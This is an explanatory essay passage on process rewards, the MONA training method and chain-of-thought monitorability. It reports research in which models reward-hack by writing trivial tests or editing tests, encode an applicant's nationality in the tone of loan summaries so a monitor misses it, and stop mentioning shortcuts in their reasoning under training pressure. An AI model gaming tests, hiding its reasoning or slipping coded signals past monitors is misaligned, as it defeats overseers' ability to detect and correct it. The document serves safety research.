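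Ought also expected strong pressure toward outcome-based training. End-to-end training can almost always improve a system's performance on any single measure of success, but the system's parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones. A reader's comment on Ought's essay suggests that developers may do better to use their limited human supervision to specify outcomes. This is a serious objection for tasks with many valid solutions, because developers can apply one good property check to every rollout, while step approval needs a new judgment for every step.

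OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced Lightman and colleagues' results, argued that process supervision also has a safety benefit. It rewards a model for writing a chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, that people approve of. Safety methods often make a model less capable, an effect called an alignment tax. OpenAI described the tax as negative for process supervision, at least in mathematics, because the method also gave better answers. But in that experiment the PRM only chose among finished solutions and didn't train a policy.

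People can't approve every reasoning step themselves during training. DeepSeek-R1 used 512 rollouts per training step. If each rollout had ten reasoning steps, people would have to make 5,120 judgments before every update. In practice, a trained model has to judge the steps instead, and policies can learn to get high scores from it with empty or padded solutions.

### Rewarding foresight instead of consequences

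Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that limits reward hacking even when the overseer can't detect it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

r_i + the expected value of (r_(i+1) + r_(i+2) + …)

so an early action gets credit for everything that follows from it. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises only

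r_i + approval_i

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight, not from discovering what happens to earn reward later.

Many of the process rewards in earlier sections don't meet this condition. TACO, VeriGate and labels from sampled continuations can all reinforce a step because of what follows it, even if no one understands why it worked. Unlike Ng and colleagues' progress bonuses, MONA is meant to change which policy is best.

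Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to influence the approval it receives for that action, for instance by making a bad action look sensible. MONA therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one, and doesn't address hacks within a single step, which require other methods. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy won't hack over several steps for some other reason, because it only removes the reward for multi-step hacking.

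### An experiment with tests and code

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a short Python exercise and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also counted the program's reward towards the tests.

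Take the exercise of recognising leap years. One set of tests contains ten leap years, so a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. A more thorough set includes 1900 and some ordinary years, and suppose the policy's programs pass 70% of it on average:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Average reward for the program | Credit to the tests, ordinary training | Credit to the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
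| Ten leap years | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thorough set | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours the weak tests because they make the second step easy. MONA rewards both sets equally, which removes the incentive to write weak tests but doesn't teach the policy to write thorough ones.

The results matched this reasoning. Over ten training runs for each method, the ordinary policy learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same expected output. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. The MONA policy earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both policies tried weak tests during training, so MONA's success wasn't due to failing to discover the trick.

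The ordinary policy also received a separate reward for each step. Process rewards alone didn't prevent the hack, because the step that wrote the tests still got credit for the final result. The experiment was somewhat artificial, since it had only two steps and the model was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that there would be room for improvement. MONA also can't stop the policy from hard-coding the expected outputs into its program, because that takes only one step.

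### What MONA gives up

A MONA policy will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than a policy that can also optimise for later rewards. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, but some could have come from good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because the overseer would not have approved it.

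A compromise is to count the rewards for the next few steps and rely on approval after that. One test of this used a simple grid game in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the game. Each box earns 1 point, so the agent can get more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Counting rewards over more steps tended to make the agent better at the task, but also more likely to block the camera.

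Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not be able to evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### When the overseer doesn't recognise a valid solution

This drawback is most serious for tasks with many valid solutions, because an overseer may reject a sound step just for being unfamiliar. Suppose a chemist scores the first reactions of two synthesis routes. The familiar reaction gets 0.8 but leads to a successful route only 30% of the time, while the unfamiliar one gets 0.3 and leads to success 90% of the time. If success adds 1 point, ordinary training credits the unfamiliar reaction with 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and the familiar one with 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. MONA uses only the chemist's scores, so it favours the familiar reaction. Further training doesn't correct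 the mistake, because the later success never counts towards the first reaction.

One reply is that the overseer doesn't need to know a solution in advance to approve it. Under the strictest form of approval that Farquhar and colleagues list, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This would exclude any route that the chemist couldn't complete. Under a less strict form, which the researchers used in their main experiments, the action only has to look useful if the agent carries on. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. The chemists usually preferred RetroRLFF's proposals to the patent record, which shows that experts can recognise merit in an unrecorded solution.

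The agent could also explain each step before the overseer scores it. An explanation may keep the overseer from scoring a valid but unfamiliar step too low, but it also gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer.

A developer can also put more effort into the judgment. Approval is given during training, so it can be slow, and it could come from a research team or a prediction market. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that a stronger predictor may lead the overseer to reward a hack. If traders notice that a trick will earn a high score, they will predict that score, and the overseer will approve the trick without understanding it.

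Imperfect approval can still be good enough. In the grid game, even with random noise added to the approval, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well and left the camera alone. But an overseer who distrusts a particular method will reject it every time, which is worse than random noise.

None of these replies helps when a step is sound but no available overseer can see its value. This matters more when a program can reliably check the result, as it can for many mathematics problems, because using MONA then sacrifices unfamiliar solutions that an outcome-based method would reward. It matters less when nobody can check the result, since an outcome reward couldn't have identified the better solution either.

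### Rewarding actions and rewarding written reasoning

The safety argument for process rewards is weaker when a step is a passage of reasoning than when it is an action, such as a tool call. This is because a program can check an action's effects, whereas a policy can change what it writes about an action without changing the action itself.

Developers can also monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward affects the reasoning only indirectly, through how the reasoning contributes to a good final answer. The reasoning can therefore contain what training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o look for reward hacking in another model's coding work. GPT-4o detected much more when it could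 read that model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time, while a shortcut, such as editing the tests, always earns 1 point. The developer can deduct 1 point when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, or when a check finds it in the finished work. If that check finds 70% of shortcuts, the average rewards are:

| What the policy does | Penalty based on the reasoning | Penalty based on the work |
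|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0.3 |

A silent shortcut is the best choice under the first penalty, while honesty is the best choice under the second, but only because the check finds more than 60% of shortcuts. Checks on actions can also be gamed, for example with tool calls that look useful but contribute nothing.

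Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows how much a model can convey in text that passes a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time.

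With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. The summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 included praise for a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant included a warning that the margin was extremely low. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary policy's performance fell sharply. The MONA policy's barely changed, and it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

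The incentive to write coded summaries came from the later decision, not from the penalty for mentioning nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still used the code. The coding also returned under MONA when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed model made from each summary.

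### Training that made shortcuts harder to see

Rewards that depend on a model's reasoning can lead the model to conceal its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

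Meanwhile, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the total had increased.

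In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the reward's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Similar pressure can arise by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article from Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research warns that such accidents can make a model look better aligned than it is, and that later models trained on its reasoning may inherit the habit.

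A PRM can create the same pressure even when used as intended. If it is trained to favour steps that people endorse, it will give a low score to a line in which the model plans to edit the tests. The policy can raise its score by giving up the plan or by leaving out the line. OpenAI's 2023 argument assumed that reasoning endorsed by people would also be the reasoning behind the answer, and Google's run shows how a reward can make that assumption false. The run concerned shortcuts, so it doesn't establish that policies hide algebra mistakes from a PRM. But a higher step score is weak evidence of better behaviour when it depends only on the model's account of what it did.

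Many safety researchers now advise against basing rewards on a model's reasoning. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes reinforcement learning with rewards based only on the model's actions, to avoid teaching the model to trick a grader. A developer who follows this advice can still use process rewards for tool calls, or for the steps of a finished solution that the model writes after its private reasoning.

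The separation isn't perfect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising content in a model's output can also change its written reasoning, even though the judge never sees that reasoning. Monitoring may become harder for other reasons too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains.

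*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) challenges the idea that developers should never reward reasoning. The paper's reward uses mutual information to measure how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the model's own output. If a model is equally likely to accept or reject a loan, reasoning that reveals the decision provides one bit of information, while a stock phrase that fits either decision provides none. The reward needs no monitor or labels, and it doesn't favour reasoning for sounding acceptable.

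They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor. However, mutual information can be high even when people can't read the connection. The coded loan summaries, for example, carried a lot of information about the decision, but the monitor missed it.
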